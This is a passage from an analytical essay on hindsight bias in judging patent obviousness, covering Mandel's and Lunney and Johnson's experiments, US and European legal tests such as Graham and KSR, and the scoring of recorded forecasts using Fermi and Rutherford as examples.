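Since warnings did not work, Mandel proposed in 2006 to keep the invention from jurors at first (quoted in 271 Patent Blog). Before the trial, without the jury present, the judge would decide which prior art was relevant and what problem the invention solved. The lawyers and their experts would then present the prior art, the problem and the skills of people in the field to the jury, without mentioning the invention. The jury would decide whether *any* solution would have been obvious.

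If the jury says no solution was obvious, then the invention was not obvious either. If the jury says a solution was obvious, the judge reveals the invention and asks whether that particular solution was obvious. At this stage jurors would write down reasons why the inventor might have failed, which is similar to the methods that reduced the bias in experiments on research results.

Judges have usually read the patent already, so the procedure works only with juries, which at the time decided more than 70 percent of patent trials. In 2007 Mandel recommended splitting the decision at the US Patent Office as well. The Supreme Court decided its case that year without adopting such a procedure, and Mandel (2008) criticized the Court for doing too little about hindsight bias even though it recognized the problem.

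Experiments have not shown a divided decision to be "far more accurate", although 271 Patent Blog claims they have. Mandel compared people who knew the invention with people who did not, and no one ran a two-stage trial. Measuring accuracy would also require knowing which inventions really were obvious. Mandel's results do suggest how a divided decision would change verdicts. In all four of his foresight groups, most people said that no solution would have been obvious, so most patents like these would probably survive the first stage.

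English courts apply a similar idea to expert witnesses. The judge Richard Arnold recommended an order known as sequential unmasking, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An expert first describes what people in the field commonly knew, then reads the prior art and says what it would have made obvious, and only then sees the patent. Another judge, Richard Meade, has called this a counsel of perfection, an ideal often out of reach, partly because an expert may already know the invention.

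The two-stage trial would face the same difficulties. *How do you protect patents from judicial and expert hindsight?* (Mumby, 2018) reports on a London School of Economics seminar where the patent litigator Dominic Adair described them. A company facing an unexpected lawsuit may have only six weeks to find experts and prepare its case against the patent. Where the inventor's achievement was to notice a problem, lawyers can hardly ask an expert about the field without revealing the problem. A jury in Mandel's first stage would also hear the problem stated, so for such inventions it would learn the most important part of the solution before answering.

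The judge Colin Birss, who sent comments to the seminar, thought blinding in patent cases was flawed because experts are there to educate the court, not to serve as test subjects, and because judges would also have to read the documents in the right order. Arnold accepted that blinding could be expensive or impossible, but suggested that judges should compensate by leaning toward the patent holder, since hindsight favors the party attacking the patent.

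The seminar began with an experiment by Christopher Robertson and Siva Thambisetty. The audience read a patent dispute and a short expert report, then estimated how likely the court was to find the patent obvious. For half of them, the report explained what the expert had done to avoid hindsight. The results were the opposite of what the researchers expected, but the sample was small and the exercise was rushed. The experiment tested how an audience that knew the invention reacted to the expert's precautions, not whether the precautions made the expert more accurate.

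### Objections to Mandel's design

Lunney and Johnson want courts to enforce the obviousness requirement more strictly and think fear of hindsight has made them too lenient. They accept that Mandel found a large difference, but doubt that it shows a bias.

One objection is that the two groups answered different questions. According to Lunney and Johnson, Mandel asked the foresight group whether *a* solution was obvious and the hindsight group whether *this* solution was. The foresight group therefore had to consider whether the problem had a solution at all. This is a flaw, because small changes in wording can have large effects on survey answers.

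However, it is unlikely to explain the gap. Anyone who thinks a particular solution is obvious should also think that some solution is obvious, so people who answer consistently would say yes to the broader question at least as often. Doubt about whether a solution exists is also part of what makes inventing difficult, and it seems to have stopped Ray Fulkerson just short of a proof about perfect graphs.

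Lunney and Johnson also object that Mandel's participants had too little information. A real jury hears long testimony about the inventor's failed attempts and how the existing products and principles fit together, but Mandel's participants had a page about a field they did not know. Lunney and Johnson think such people would almost inevitably judge how hard the problem was by the invention itself, the one thing they could easily understand.

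The lawsuit over the baseball gives this some support. The real jury knew the invention and still found that the challenger had not proved it obvious, while 76 percent of Mandel's hindsight group called it obvious. But in court a challenger needs clear and convincing evidence, so jurors who think an invention was probably obvious may still have to uphold the patent. Mandel had acknowledged that he had simplified his materials, but did not think this affected the validity of his results.

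### The toothbrush experiment

Lunney and Johnson then ran their own experiment with students. According to its materials, ordinary toothbrushes are cheap but miss some areas, many people don't use dental floss, and ultrasonic toothbrushes are expensive. The problem was to design a cheap toothbrush that cleaned as well as floss between the teeth and as well as an ultrasonic brush behind them.

| Condition | What participants knew | Share who called it obvious |
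|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The existing products and the problem | 48% (a solution) |
| Hindsight | Also that someone had solved the problem, and how | 70% (a solution) |
| Four candidates | Also that one of four designs was real, but not which one | 38% (the real design) |
| Four candidates after an attempt | The same, after trying to think of a solution | 58% (the real design) |

The first two conditions repeat Mandel's comparison. The 22-point gap between them was statistically significant (p = 0.04, d ≈ 0.51). It is smaller than Mandel's gaps, but it weakens the objection about wording because Lunney and Johnson describe both groups as judging whether "a solution" would be obvious.

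The condition with four candidate designs separates knowing that a solution exists from knowing what it is, which hindsight usually combines. Participants read that someone had invented and patented one of the designs and that nobody had ever developed the other three, and then judged whether each was obvious. Thirty-eight percent called the real invention obvious, which is not significantly different from the 48 percent in the foresight condition (p = 0.419).

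Lunney and Johnson conclude that this partial hindsight does not always change judgments, but they admit that they cannot tell why it had no effect here. Participants did not know which design was real, but they also saw three alternatives. Considering alternatives is one of the few things that has reduced hindsight bias elsewhere, so the condition may have removed a bias that would otherwise have appeared.

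The question had changed as well, which is the flaw that Lunney and Johnson criticized in Mandel's study. The foresight group judged whether *a* solution would be obvious, and the group with four candidates judged each design separately. These were the answers for each design, with the real one always second:

| Condition | First design | Second design (real) | Third design | Fourth design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
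| Four candidates | 90% | 38% | 16% | 6% |
| Four candidates after an attempt | 56% | 58% | 18% | 48% |

The comparison is very different if the question is whether any solution was obvious. Since 90 percent called the first design obvious, at least 90 percent thought some solution was, compared with 48 percent of the foresight group. Some of the 90 percent may have found the first design obvious without believing it would work. Even so, seeing a list of possible answers seems to have made the problem look much easier.

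Lunney and Johnson suggest that the steady fall from 90 to 6 percent may be an order effect, in which participants who know that a solution exists are eager to call the first one they see obvious. If so, some of Mandel's hindsight group may also have been trying to give the "right" answer. But the designs always appeared in the same order, so the first design may have been the most obvious. Showing the designs in a different order to each participant would have distinguished between the two explanations.

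In the last condition, participants wrote down their own ideas before seeing the candidates. Lunney and Johnson hoped this would make them approach the problem more as a practitioner would. The share of "obvious" answers no longer fell from the first design to the last, and the share who called the real design obvious rose from 38 to 58 percent (p = 0.07). But the percentage for the fourth design may be wrong. The four percentages for this condition amount to 90 answers of "obvious" from 50 people, while Lunney and Johnson report 80. The total would be correct if the fourth percentage were 28 instead of 48.

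Lunney and Johnson make a strong argument from the 58 percent. They suggest that people without technical training overestimate how hard a problem is because they cannot see how the prior art fits together. Trying the problem or reading the solution corrects this, so hindsight may lead lay people to roughly the answer a skilled person would give. In support, they point out that 58 percent is not significantly different from the 70 percent in full hindsight (p = 0.298).

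But 58 percent is no further from the 48 percent in foresight than from the hindsight figure, and that difference would not be significant either. Each of the last two conditions had 50 participants, and the reported p-values imply about 50 in each of the others. With groups of that size, a true difference of 12 points would reach significance less than a quarter of the time, so the experiment cannot show that people who attempted the problem judged it as the hindsight group did.

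Attempting the problem also had the opposite effect from the one Hom and Ciaramitaro found with anagrams, which looked harder to people who had worked on them. Writing a few lines about toothbrushes may be too little work to show anyone how hard the problem is. Thirteen of the 50 participants wrote no solution, and seven of these 13 then called the real design obvious. They may have thought a dental engineer would have found it easily, but their own attempt gave them no reason to think so.

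### Whether the difference is a bias

Lunney and Johnson's most important objection is that a difference between the two groups does not show which is closer to the correct answer, so it does not show that the hindsight group is biased. Even a perfect experiment would have this problem. If the baseball was obvious, the 76 percent of the hindsight group who called it obvious were right and the foresight group was mistaken.

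Lunney and Johnson suggest comparing the answers with the outcomes of the two lawsuits. In each case two judges thought the invention obvious and two thought its obviousness not proven, and the baseball jury agreed with the second pair. From this split, and because parties tend to settle clear cases, they infer that about 50 to 70 percent of people should have called the inventions obvious, which is closer to Mandel's hindsight results than to his foresight results. They concede that this standard is unsatisfactory, because the courts' doctrine already reflects a view about hindsight. A more basic problem is that every judge and juror in those cases knew the invention, so their decisions may be biased in the same way.

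Lunney and Johnson prefer an economic standard. They want the law to uphold patents for inventions that turned out to be hard, because nobody would finish such work without a reward, and to reject patents for those that turned out to be easy. Under that standard, information about what happened during the work is useful evidence. That may be good policy, but an invention can be expensive to develop even if any competent engineer would have thought of it. They also argue that knowledge of the invention is not hindsight, because the invention comes into existence at the moment of invention, not afterward. But how obvious it was to competent people working just beforehand depends on what they knew, and they did not yet know of the invention.

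The legal scholar Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that information about outcomes can be legitimate evidence in court, since a bad outcome can be a sign of a bad decision. Similarly, a short and simple solution can be evidence that a problem was easy, as the calculation with Bayes' rule showed. So the answer people give without knowing the solution is not automatically the right one.

Mandel does not appear to have replied to Lunney and Johnson. He repeated his results in 2016 without mentioning their critique, but he conceded much of their point by writing that it is not possible to know whether any given invention is actually obvious. He had argued in 2007 that the harm from hindsight was known, while the danger of overcorrecting for it was only conjecture, but the harm is known only if the foresight group's answers are roughly right.

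Those answers could be wrong in either direction. Lunney and Johnson say that law students may not see connections an engineer would see at once, which would make the true share higher than 24 percent. Mandel points out that people with less understanding can also miss how complex a technical problem is. The foresight group also had help that no inventor gets, because someone who knew the invention had chosen the relevant prior art and stated the problem.

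Lunney and Johnson illustrate this danger with an American judge's image of the inventor in a workshop with the prior art hanging on the walls. They add that the walls must hold all the prior art, including the useless parts, because the task can look trivially easy when only the useful parts are on display. Mandel's page and their own description of toothbrushes both left out most of the useless prior art, which would make the true share lower.

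Better evidence comes from tasks where researchers can measure the truth. Mandel cites an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythms of well-known tunes and predicted that listeners would recognize half of them, but the listeners recognized 3 percent. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and could not imagine how the taps sounded without it. Kelley and Jacoby's study of anagrams gave a similar result.

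Knowing the answer made people less accurate in these experiments. It would be surprising if knowing about an invention made them more accurate, so Mandel's gap is probably at least partly bias. It is unknown how much of the gap is bias and how much is a reasonable response to new information.

### Judges, examiners and engineers

271 Patent Blog's account of the 2006 article suggests that Mandel also found the bias in judges and patent examiners, but his 2016 article shows that these claims rest on other research. The result for judges comes from a 2001 study that included a civil rights case, in which knowing the outcome changed the decisions of 24 percent of them. The claim that examiners are slightly less biased comes from Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's meta-analysis, which found that the effect was 0.2 standard deviations smaller in people familiar with a task. As of 2026, no published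 experiment appears to have tested Mandel's design on judges, examiners or working engineers.

Mandel instead looked for the effect of expertise in real decisions. If technical knowledge protects against hindsight bias, the technically trained judges of the Patent Office's appeal board should find inventions not obvious more often than ordinary federal judges. In appeals by inventors whose applications the office had rejected, the board sided with the inventor in 37 percent of cases and the federal appeals court in 10 percent, as predicted. But when competitors challenged patents already granted, the board upheld 21 percent of them and federal trial courts upheld 58 percent. The tribunals hear different cases under different rules, so neither comparison is strong evidence about hindsight bias.

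*Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* describes a large three-year trial in which leading scientific experts gave their views on randomly selected pending US patent applications. The trial tested whether outside review helps examiners, who have little time to search the prior art. It did not compare experts who knew about an invention with experts who did not.

A direct test would give engineers the prior art and the problem, and count how many come up with the invention. Judging their answers would be harder than judging answers to anagrams, but the count would show whether the foresight or the hindsight group was more accurate. Lunney and Johnson had the data for a rough version, since 37 of their 50 participants wrote down an idea for the toothbrush, but they did not report how many described the actual invention.

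## How patent offices and courts judge obviousness

Patent officials and judges were assessing past inventions long before psychologists began to study hindsight bias. According to Mandel, they decide whether an invention was obvious in hundreds of thousands of applications a year in the United States alone. They have also long known that a solved problem looks easy. *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2007), a survey in the Harvard Law Review, quotes the Court's 1882 remark that once an invention succeeds, anyone may think "that he could have done it as well". It also quotes a line from John Milton's *Paradise Lost* about an invention that was "so easy it seemed / Once found".

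### The legal test

Holte and Sichelman (2019), in *Cycles of Obviousness*, trace the nonobviousness requirement back to fifteenth-century Venice, which appears to have refused patents for inventions that would have arisen anyway in the ordinary course of progress. The US Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in 1851, in a case about doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of wood or metal. The Court held that an improvement did not deserve a patent if it took no more ingenuity than an ordinary mechanic had. Congress wrote the rule into the Patent Act in 1952, requiring that an invention not be "obvious" to a competent practitioner. It added that the way the inventor arrived at the invention does not matter, so a sudden idea can earn a patent as easily as ten years of work.

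The method for judging obviousness comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Graham v. John Deere Co.* (1966), as published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. A judge or examiner establishes what the prior art contained, how the invention differs from it, and how skilled ordinary practitioners in the field were. They then decide whether the differences would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill.

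Whether an invention counts as obvious depends on the reference date, because prior art accumulates. In American law, that date used to be when the inventor made the invention. For applications filed since March 2013, it is just before the filing date.

The person of ordinary skill is also presumed to know far more than any real practitioner. In *Graham* the Supreme Court called it irrelevant that nobody had looked up a helpful earlier patent in the Patent Office's files. An invention can therefore be legally obvious even though competent people were unlikely to find it, because nobody had read the document that made it easy.

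Neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has ever said how large a step an invention must take to be nonobvious. Courts have no formula for obviousness like the one for negligence, under which a person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm. That is probably why Judge Learned Hand called the earlier standard a "fugitive, impalpable, wayward, and vague" phantom.

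Judges already know about the invention when they assess whether it was obvious. According to the Harvard survey, hindsight can affect them both when they work out how much an ordinary practitioner knew at the time and when they decide whether that person would have found the invention obvious.

### A brace under a sewing machine

In 1897 a federal appeals court had to decide whether a very small change to a sewing machine deserved a patent. The machine stood on a table, and the user worked a pedal underneath to turn a wheel. Inventors had already tried several ways of mounting the shaft that carried this mechanism, which Judge Wallace described in *Schenck v. Singer Manuf'g Co*.

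| Patent | What held the shaft | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stoop, 1864 | Both legs of the table | The shaft was nearly as long as the table, heavy, and shook with the table top |
| McCann, 1871 | One leg only | The shaft tended to sag and jam, which caused wear |
| Brill, 1872 | One leg and a hanger bolted to the table top | The shaft shook with the table top |
| Miller and Diehl, 1880 | One leg and the center of an X-shaped brace between the legs | None of the above |

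Miller and Diehl's brace was not new. Leavitt had patented a table with one by 1872, and Singer had used almost identical braces in its own machines for years, but only to make the frame stronger. The new design required moving Leavitt's brace and resting one end of Brill's short shaft on it. Wallace conceded that this now seemed very simple.

He upheld the patent anyway because skilled people had missed the solution for years. Manufacturers had settled on McCann's single support, whose defects were obvious to everyone, and inventors kept trying to improve it. Singer itself used that design from 1865 to 1879 and employed a vast number of skilled workmen. For several of those years its machines had both the faulty bearing and the brace that could have fixed it, but none of the workmen thought to use the brace that way. Singer later put the new bearing in more than nine million machines.

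Wallace let a record of failure outweigh the impression of obviousness that a simple solution gives, much as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule recommends. However, the record is weaker than he made it sound. He wrote of nearly 20 years, but 1864 to 1880 is 16. The combination also needed Brill's shaft and Leavitt's brace, both patented in 1872, so all the published pieces were available for only about eight years. Nor did he say how many workmen were trying to improve the bearing, and mechanics who were busy assembling machines shouldn't be counted as having tried and failed.

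The best evidence is Singer's own experience. For eight years the company had the problem and the brace in the same product without making the change, and later sales show how much a better bearing was worth to it. That is still a good reason to doubt that the change was as easy as it looks.

### Secondary considerations

In *Graham*, the Supreme Court made commercial success, a long-felt but unsolved need, and the failure of others part of the obviousness test. Courts call such evidence secondary considerations. The Court said it may help guard against hindsight, and it is also easier for judges to assess than engineering. In the same decision, the Court ruled against a patent that seemed to have all three.

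The patent covered a sprayer for insecticide bottles. In the late 1940s the manufacturer Cook Chemical bought plastic pumps from a supplier, Calmar, and hung each one in a cardboard holder on the neck of a bottle. Workers had to do this by hand, and sprayers broke or disappeared on the way to the customer. Cook Chemical urged Calmar to develop a leakproof pump that a machine could fit into the bottle, but Calmar did not fully succeed. In 1956 Baxter Scoggin, a Cook Chemical employee, perfected one, and it soon came into wide use.

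The lower courts upheld the patent, and one judge argued that Scoggin had taken the last step when others could not. But the Patent Office had rejected Scoggin's broad claims to the whole device and approved only small features of the cap, mainly a raised rib that formed a seal. An inventor named Livingstone had patented a very similar seal in 1953, for containers with pouring spouts. The Supreme Court concluded that the remaining differences were apparent once Livingstone's patent existed, and that failures before 1953 were irrelevant.

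A useful rule for judging any breakthrough is that failed attempts show a step was hard only if the people who failed had everything the successful person had. By that rule, Scoggin's invention followed three years of relevant failure, compared with eight for the sewing machine. The Court went further, because it did not matter to the judges whether anyone in the insecticide business had heard of Livingstone.

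In *Graham*, the Court also used the kind of reasoning it warned against. The other patent in the decision was for a clamp that let a plow's shank bend when it hit a rock. The Court wrote that a skilled person, "given the fact" that the shank would work better if it could flex along its whole length, would immediately see how to rearrange the parts. But noticing that fact may have been the hard part. The Court also had other grounds for its ruling. The patent holder had not mentioned flexing to the Patent Office, the holder's own expert did not think it very important, and an earlier clamp already contained every element.

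Secondary considerations can also mislead in the other direction. According to the Harvard survey, too many other factors affect them. A product may sell well because of its price or advertising, for example. Lunney and Johnson point out that courts contradict themselves when they forbid hindsight and in the next sentence rely on commercial success, which happens after the invention. The contradiction is partly a matter of wording. In the experiments, knowing the answer distorts judgment, and sales figures do not make a judge know the answer any better. Still, of the three signs, only the failure of others bears directly on how difficult the invention was.

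### Requiring a reason to combine

In 1982 Congress created the Federal Circuit, a court that hears nearly all American patent appeals. Its judges worried that anyone who has seen an invention can use it as a set of instructions for picking the right pieces out of the prior art, so they developed the "teaching, suggestion, or motivation" test. Under this test, a combination of known elements was obvious only if the prior art, the nature of the problem or the knowledge of skilled people gave some reason to combine them, and whoever challenged a patent had to identify that reason.

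The test coincided with a sharp drop in findings of obviousness. When patent holders sued and lost between the 1940s and 1982, obviousness was the reason about 65 percent of the time, according to Lunney and Johnson. That share was less than 15 percent from 1984 to 2001 and less than 5 percent in 2005. It would also fall if patent holders began to lose more often for other reasons, but a drop this large is hard to explain that way. Mandel's mock jurors gave much the same verdicts with or without the test, but the Federal Circuit's judges could use it to overturn a lower court.

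The U.S. Supreme Court's *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc* (2007) loosened the test. The dispute was about gas pedals that drivers can move closer or farther away. Older pedals pulled a cable, but in the mid-1990s carmakers largely switched to engines controlled by computer, and the pedal then needed an electronic sensor. Steven Engelgau patented an adjustable pedal with the sensor on a pivot point that stays still when the driver moves the pedal. Teleflex held the rights and sued its competitor KSR. The prior art included these items:

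- The Asano patent described an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot but no sensor.
- The Rixon patent described an adjustable pedal with a sensor in the footpad, where movement wore out the wires.
- The Smith patent advised putting the sensor on a fixed part of the pedal assembly to protect the wires.
- Chevrolet sold trucks with an off-the-shelf sensor at the pivot of the pedal.

The trial judge found the invention obvious. The Federal Circuit disagreed, reasoning that a designer with Engelgau's aims had no reason to consult Asano's patent, because Asano had been trying to keep the force needed to press the pedal constant. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the trial judge. It held that any need known in the field can supply a reason to combine known elements, and that a skilled person has ordinary creativity and can fit patents together like pieces of a puzzle. It also held that a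 combination may be obvious because it was obvious to try, if there was pressure to solve the problem and a finite number of identified, predictable solutions.

The Court kept the core of the old test, which is that an invention is not obvious just because all its elements already existed, since almost all inventions combine known things. But it thought rigid rules against hindsight were unnecessary if they kept judges from using common sense.

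The Supreme Court's reasoning is weakest in its choice of starting point. The Federal Circuit had in effect imagined a designer with a blank slate, while the Supreme Court imagined one who already had Asano's pedal and wanted to add a sensor. People who know the answer are the most likely to pick Asano's pedal out of all the others. But the Court also described a second route to the same design, which strengthens its case for obviousness. A designer who started with Rixon's pedal and wanted to stop the wires from wearing out would have learned from Smith to move the sensor to a fixed part. The Patent Office had approved Engelgau's claim without considering Asano's patent, so its disagreement with the Court may be due more to that omission than to hindsight.

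The same reasoning could have invalidated the patent in *Schenck*. The defects of the bearing were well known, the brace was already in the machine, and a table has only a few rigid places to mount a shaft. Only the years of failure suggested that the invention was not obvious. Teleflex could not point to a similar history, because demand for electronic pedals was only a few years old.

Critics thought the Court had taken hindsight too lightly. The Harvard survey argued that telling judges to credit a skilled person with creativity invites them to use hindsight, and that no court can write a rule that prevents both bias and undeserved patents. It preferred reform at the Patent Office, whose examiners may be slightly less biased. *Another Missed Opportunity* (Mandel, 2008) added that *KSR* was the Court's eighth decision on obviousness since 1952 and that the Court still had not defined the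 standard.

### Would, not merely could

Under the *could-would approach* in the European Patent Office's guidelines, an examiner who considers an invention obvious must show that a skilled person *would* have reached it before the filing date by changing what already existed, not just that the person *could* have. The prior art must have given the person a reason to expect an improvement, though an implicit hint is enough.

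Réti's chess study illustrates the difference between what someone could do and what they would do. Anyone who knows the rules could play its first move, since it is legal and there are only a few moves to choose from, but very few people would, because the king move seems to accomplish nothing. Once people have seen the solution, they can easily mistake the fact that someone could have played the move for evidence that someone would have.

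The examiner works in a fixed order, comparing the invention with the closest prior art, identifying the differences, stating the technical problem they solve, and finally asking whether the solution was obvious. The EPO warns in *"Ex post facto" analysis*, another part of the guidelines, that one can often describe a new idea afterwards as a series of apparently easy steps. It also reminds examiners that they found the earlier documents by searching with the invention in mind.

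Another EPO rule is harder to reconcile with that warning. An invention that takes several steps is still obvious if the problem leads the skilled person from one step to the next and each step is obvious in light of the last. If a competent engineer has a 70 percent chance of taking the right step at each of five points, each step is likely, but the chance of taking all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the whole chain is obvious only if every step is close to certain.

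Europe's newest test for obviousness comes from the Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for many EU countries. Its Court of Appeal set out the test in November 2025, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *The UPC's approach to inventive step*. The statement of the problem must not contain pointers to the solution. If there are several realistic starting points, the invention must be non-obvious from all of them. The challenger also has to show that a skilled person would have had a reasonable expectation of success, which is harder in an unexplored field. The judges added that rival teams working on the same project do not prove such an expectation, since they may only have hoped to succeed. A&O Shearman expects the new test and the EPO's to give the same result in most cases.

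The definition of the skilled person may also change. *Generative AI and the problem solution approach* (epi Information, 2025) discusses whether patent law should assume that this person consults large language models, using the Llama 2 models of 2023 as its example. If so, the relevant date would matter even more, because a model trained after the invention became public may have learned about it in training. Asking that model how obvious the invention was would introduce hindsight into the test.

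### Findings before and after KSR

Holte and Sichelman compared court decisions from before and after *KSR* and found that rulings of obviousness increased substantially in both the trial courts and the Federal Circuit, with the larger increase in the trial courts. They think judges disagree about how patents should encourage innovation, and they expect the standard to keep moving back and forth, as it has since Venetian patent law.

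Mandel collected rates from several earlier studies and added his own for 2013 to 2015. The table shows how often judges found an invention *not* obvious.

| Court and type of case | Before *KSR* | Just after *KSR* | 2013–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial courts, challenges to a granted patent | 69% (1995–2000) and 94% (2004–2007) | 59% (2007–2009) | 58% |
| Federal Circuit, challenges to a granted patent | 57% (1997–2007) | 43% (2007–2012) | 54% |
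| Federal Circuit, appeals by rejected applicants | 17% (1997–2007) | 4% (2007–2012) | 10% |

All the rates fell after the decision, which agrees with Holte and Sichelman. The size of the fall is much less certain. In the trial courts it was 10 or 35 points, depending on which earlier study one believes. Mandel also thinks the Federal Circuit is gradually returning to its earlier practice, but the 54 percent comes from only 56 decisions, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. The 10 percent in the last row is four cases out of 41.

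A patent on the same kind of pedal, sprayer or bearing had a better chance of surviving in 2005 than in 2010 because the rule judges applied changed in 2007, not because inventions suddenly became easier. The rates therefore reflect the legal standard, and only indirectly how hard the inventions were.

### How often decision-makers disagree

Mandel also used his data to examine how often different people reach the same answer about obviousness. The Patent Office's board had the same evidence as the examiner but sided with the rejected applicant in 37 percent of appeals. Since deciding by coin toss would produce disagreement 50 percent of the time, he concluded that the obviousness standard is highly indeterminate.

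The comparison with a coin is misleading because applicants choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose examiners reject 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly, and applicants appeal 50 of the wrong rejections and 85 of the correct ones. A board that never made a mistake would reverse 50 of the 135 appealed decisions, or 37 percent, although only 10 percent of the examiners' rejections were wrong. The board would correctly uphold the other 85, so a higher court would seldom have reason to disagree with it. The Federal Circuit in fact agreed with the board in 90 percent of such appeals.

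Mandel had considered this, but thought it unlikely that applicants can spot examiners' mistakes so much better than examiners can. Appeals are also cheap compared with the roughly $22,000 it costs to obtain a patent, so we would expect applicants to appeal many weak cases and lose most of them. If they appealed good and bad cases equally often, a reversal rate of 37 percent would mean that examiners and the board disagree that often. The true rate of disagreement is probably between 10 and 37 percent, which is still high for a question on which a patent may depend.

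The data give little support to the idea that technical training helps people judge obviousness. Examiners and board members are both technically trained, yet they disagreed with each other more often than the board disagreed with the Federal Circuit, where most judges lack that training. Mandel expected the reverse if training mattered much. But the Federal Circuit may defer to the board, and it sees only cases that both the examiner and the board have rejected, so its agreement with the board is weak evidence about training.

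The board was also much harsher than trial courts on granted patents. It needs only to find obviousness more likely than not, which is a lower standard of proof than the courts use. Mandel doubted that this difference could explain so large a gap, citing an experiment in which different standards led to similar verdicts. Even he found only slight support for the idea that technically trained people are less biased, and several other explanations fit the figures equally well.

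### Why verdicts do not reveal the true answer

The cases that reach a judgment are an unrepresentative sample of inventions. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that when both sides can predict the winner, they settle to save the cost of a trial. The remaining cases are uncertain, so each side should win about half of them, whatever the legal standard. If judges become stricter, disputes over weak patents settle and the win rate moves back toward half. The Federal Circuit's apparent return to its old rate could therefore have happened even if its judges were still applying the stricter rule.

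The rate need not be exactly half, because the two sides often have different amounts at stake. An accused company that loses may have to pay a license fee or redesign its product. A patent holder who loses cannot collect from anyone and may face new competitors. Holders with doubtful patents therefore have good reason to settle. Companies that exist only to collect fees on patents have to sue, or threaten to, and may take weaker cases to court. Challengers also tend to attack the most valuable patents, and an invention's value is a poor guide to how obvious it was.

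A larger sample would not solve the underlying problem, which is that the person of ordinary skill is imaginary. Psychologists can measure how hard an anagram is, but nobody can test an imaginary person. A court may uphold a patent only because the challenger failed to prove obviousness to the required standard. Judges who strike one down may have recognized an easy step, or the step may have seemed easy because the inventor had already shown it to them.

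## Forecasts recorded before a breakthrough

Patent judges have to imagine what a competent person would have thought before the invention existed. A dated forecast records how likely a breakthrough seemed to a real person who did not yet know the outcome. It is therefore the most direct check on the claim that everyone could see the breakthrough coming. Unlike a remembered prediction, it cannot shift toward the outcome. The LessWrong explainer *Hindsight Bias* recommends writing predictions down in advance for the same reason.

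### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure of the accuracy of forecasts on yes-or-no questions. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, gives the formula as (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

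In early 1939, Leo Szilard and Isidor Rabi wanted to know what the physicist Enrico Fermi thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits makes others split. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It, gives his reply as "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what "remote possibility" meant, Fermi said 10 percent. Only the last answer can be scored. In December 1942 in Chicago, Fermi ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction, so the score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81.

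That is much worse than 0.25, but it does not show that 10 percent was a bad estimate. Suppose Fermi had given 10 percent to ten unlikely outcomes and one had happened. His average score would be (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09, which is very good. A forecaster who had called all ten impossible would have scored 0.10. A single bad score is weak evidence about a forecaster. The story also comes from Szilard, who told it years later.

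Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecast affects only the first term, which is smallest when f equals p. If the score were the absolute difference instead, someone who believed the chance was 10 percent would do best by forecasting zero.

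Even an average Brier score over many questions needs a benchmark. Superforecasters, whom researchers picked for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, averaged 0.086 on a set of questions that Kučinskas and colleagues describe. The forecasting website Metaculus has defended its score of 0.207 on AI questions against the charge that it is close to a coin toss. That is better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 percent to every question, but about 70 percent of the questions on the site's main feed end in "no", and answering 30 percent to every question in such a set would score 0.21 without knowing anything about the individual questions. The share may differ for AI questions, and Metaculus reports that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines.

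### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, made a well-known failed forecast in a speech to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester on September 11, 1933. He called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Reports of the speech differ, so how wrong he was depends on which report is accurate.

| Source | What Rutherford dismissed | Did later events contradict it? |
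|---|---|---|
| *The Times*, September 12, 1933 | Gaining energy on average by bombarding atoms with protons | No |
| The same report | Looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms | Yes |
| *Nature*, September 16, 1933 | Looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms | Yes |
| A version in a later history | Using atomic energy with the means and knowledge of the time | No |
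| A. S. Eve's biography of Rutherford, 1939 | Ever controlling atomic energy well enough for commercial use, which he thought unlikely | Yes |

The physics blog Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes the *Times* and *Nature* reports. Other newspapers stated the message more strongly. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable printed in New Zealand two days later, reports Rutherford as saying that experiments had already proved hopes of atomic power to be moonshine. The *New York Herald Tribune*'s headline called an atom-powered world absurd, according to Today in Science History.

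Rutherford's remark was reasonable in context. He was talking about the proton beam of a new accelerator. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, even fast protons hit a nucleus only about once in a million tries. If each hit released 30 times the energy of one proton, the beam would return 0.003 percent of the energy put into it. Albert Einstein compared the method to shooting in the dark at scarce birds, and Niels Bohr was also doubtful.

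The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release atomic energy and deliberately played the idea down because he feared a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also mentions that fear. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's remark was not a forecast and should not be judged as one. But claims about hidden motives are hard to test, and Jenkin's reinterpretation of a famous mistake as secret foresight warrants the same suspicion as any other judgment made in hindsight.

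### Szilard's idea, in his memory and in his patent

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. Wattenberg (1993) writes in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* that Szilard took it as a personal challenge. Szilard recalled that he was crossing a street when he thought that some element might release two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them as they repel protons. A large enough lump of such an element would sustain the reaction by itself.

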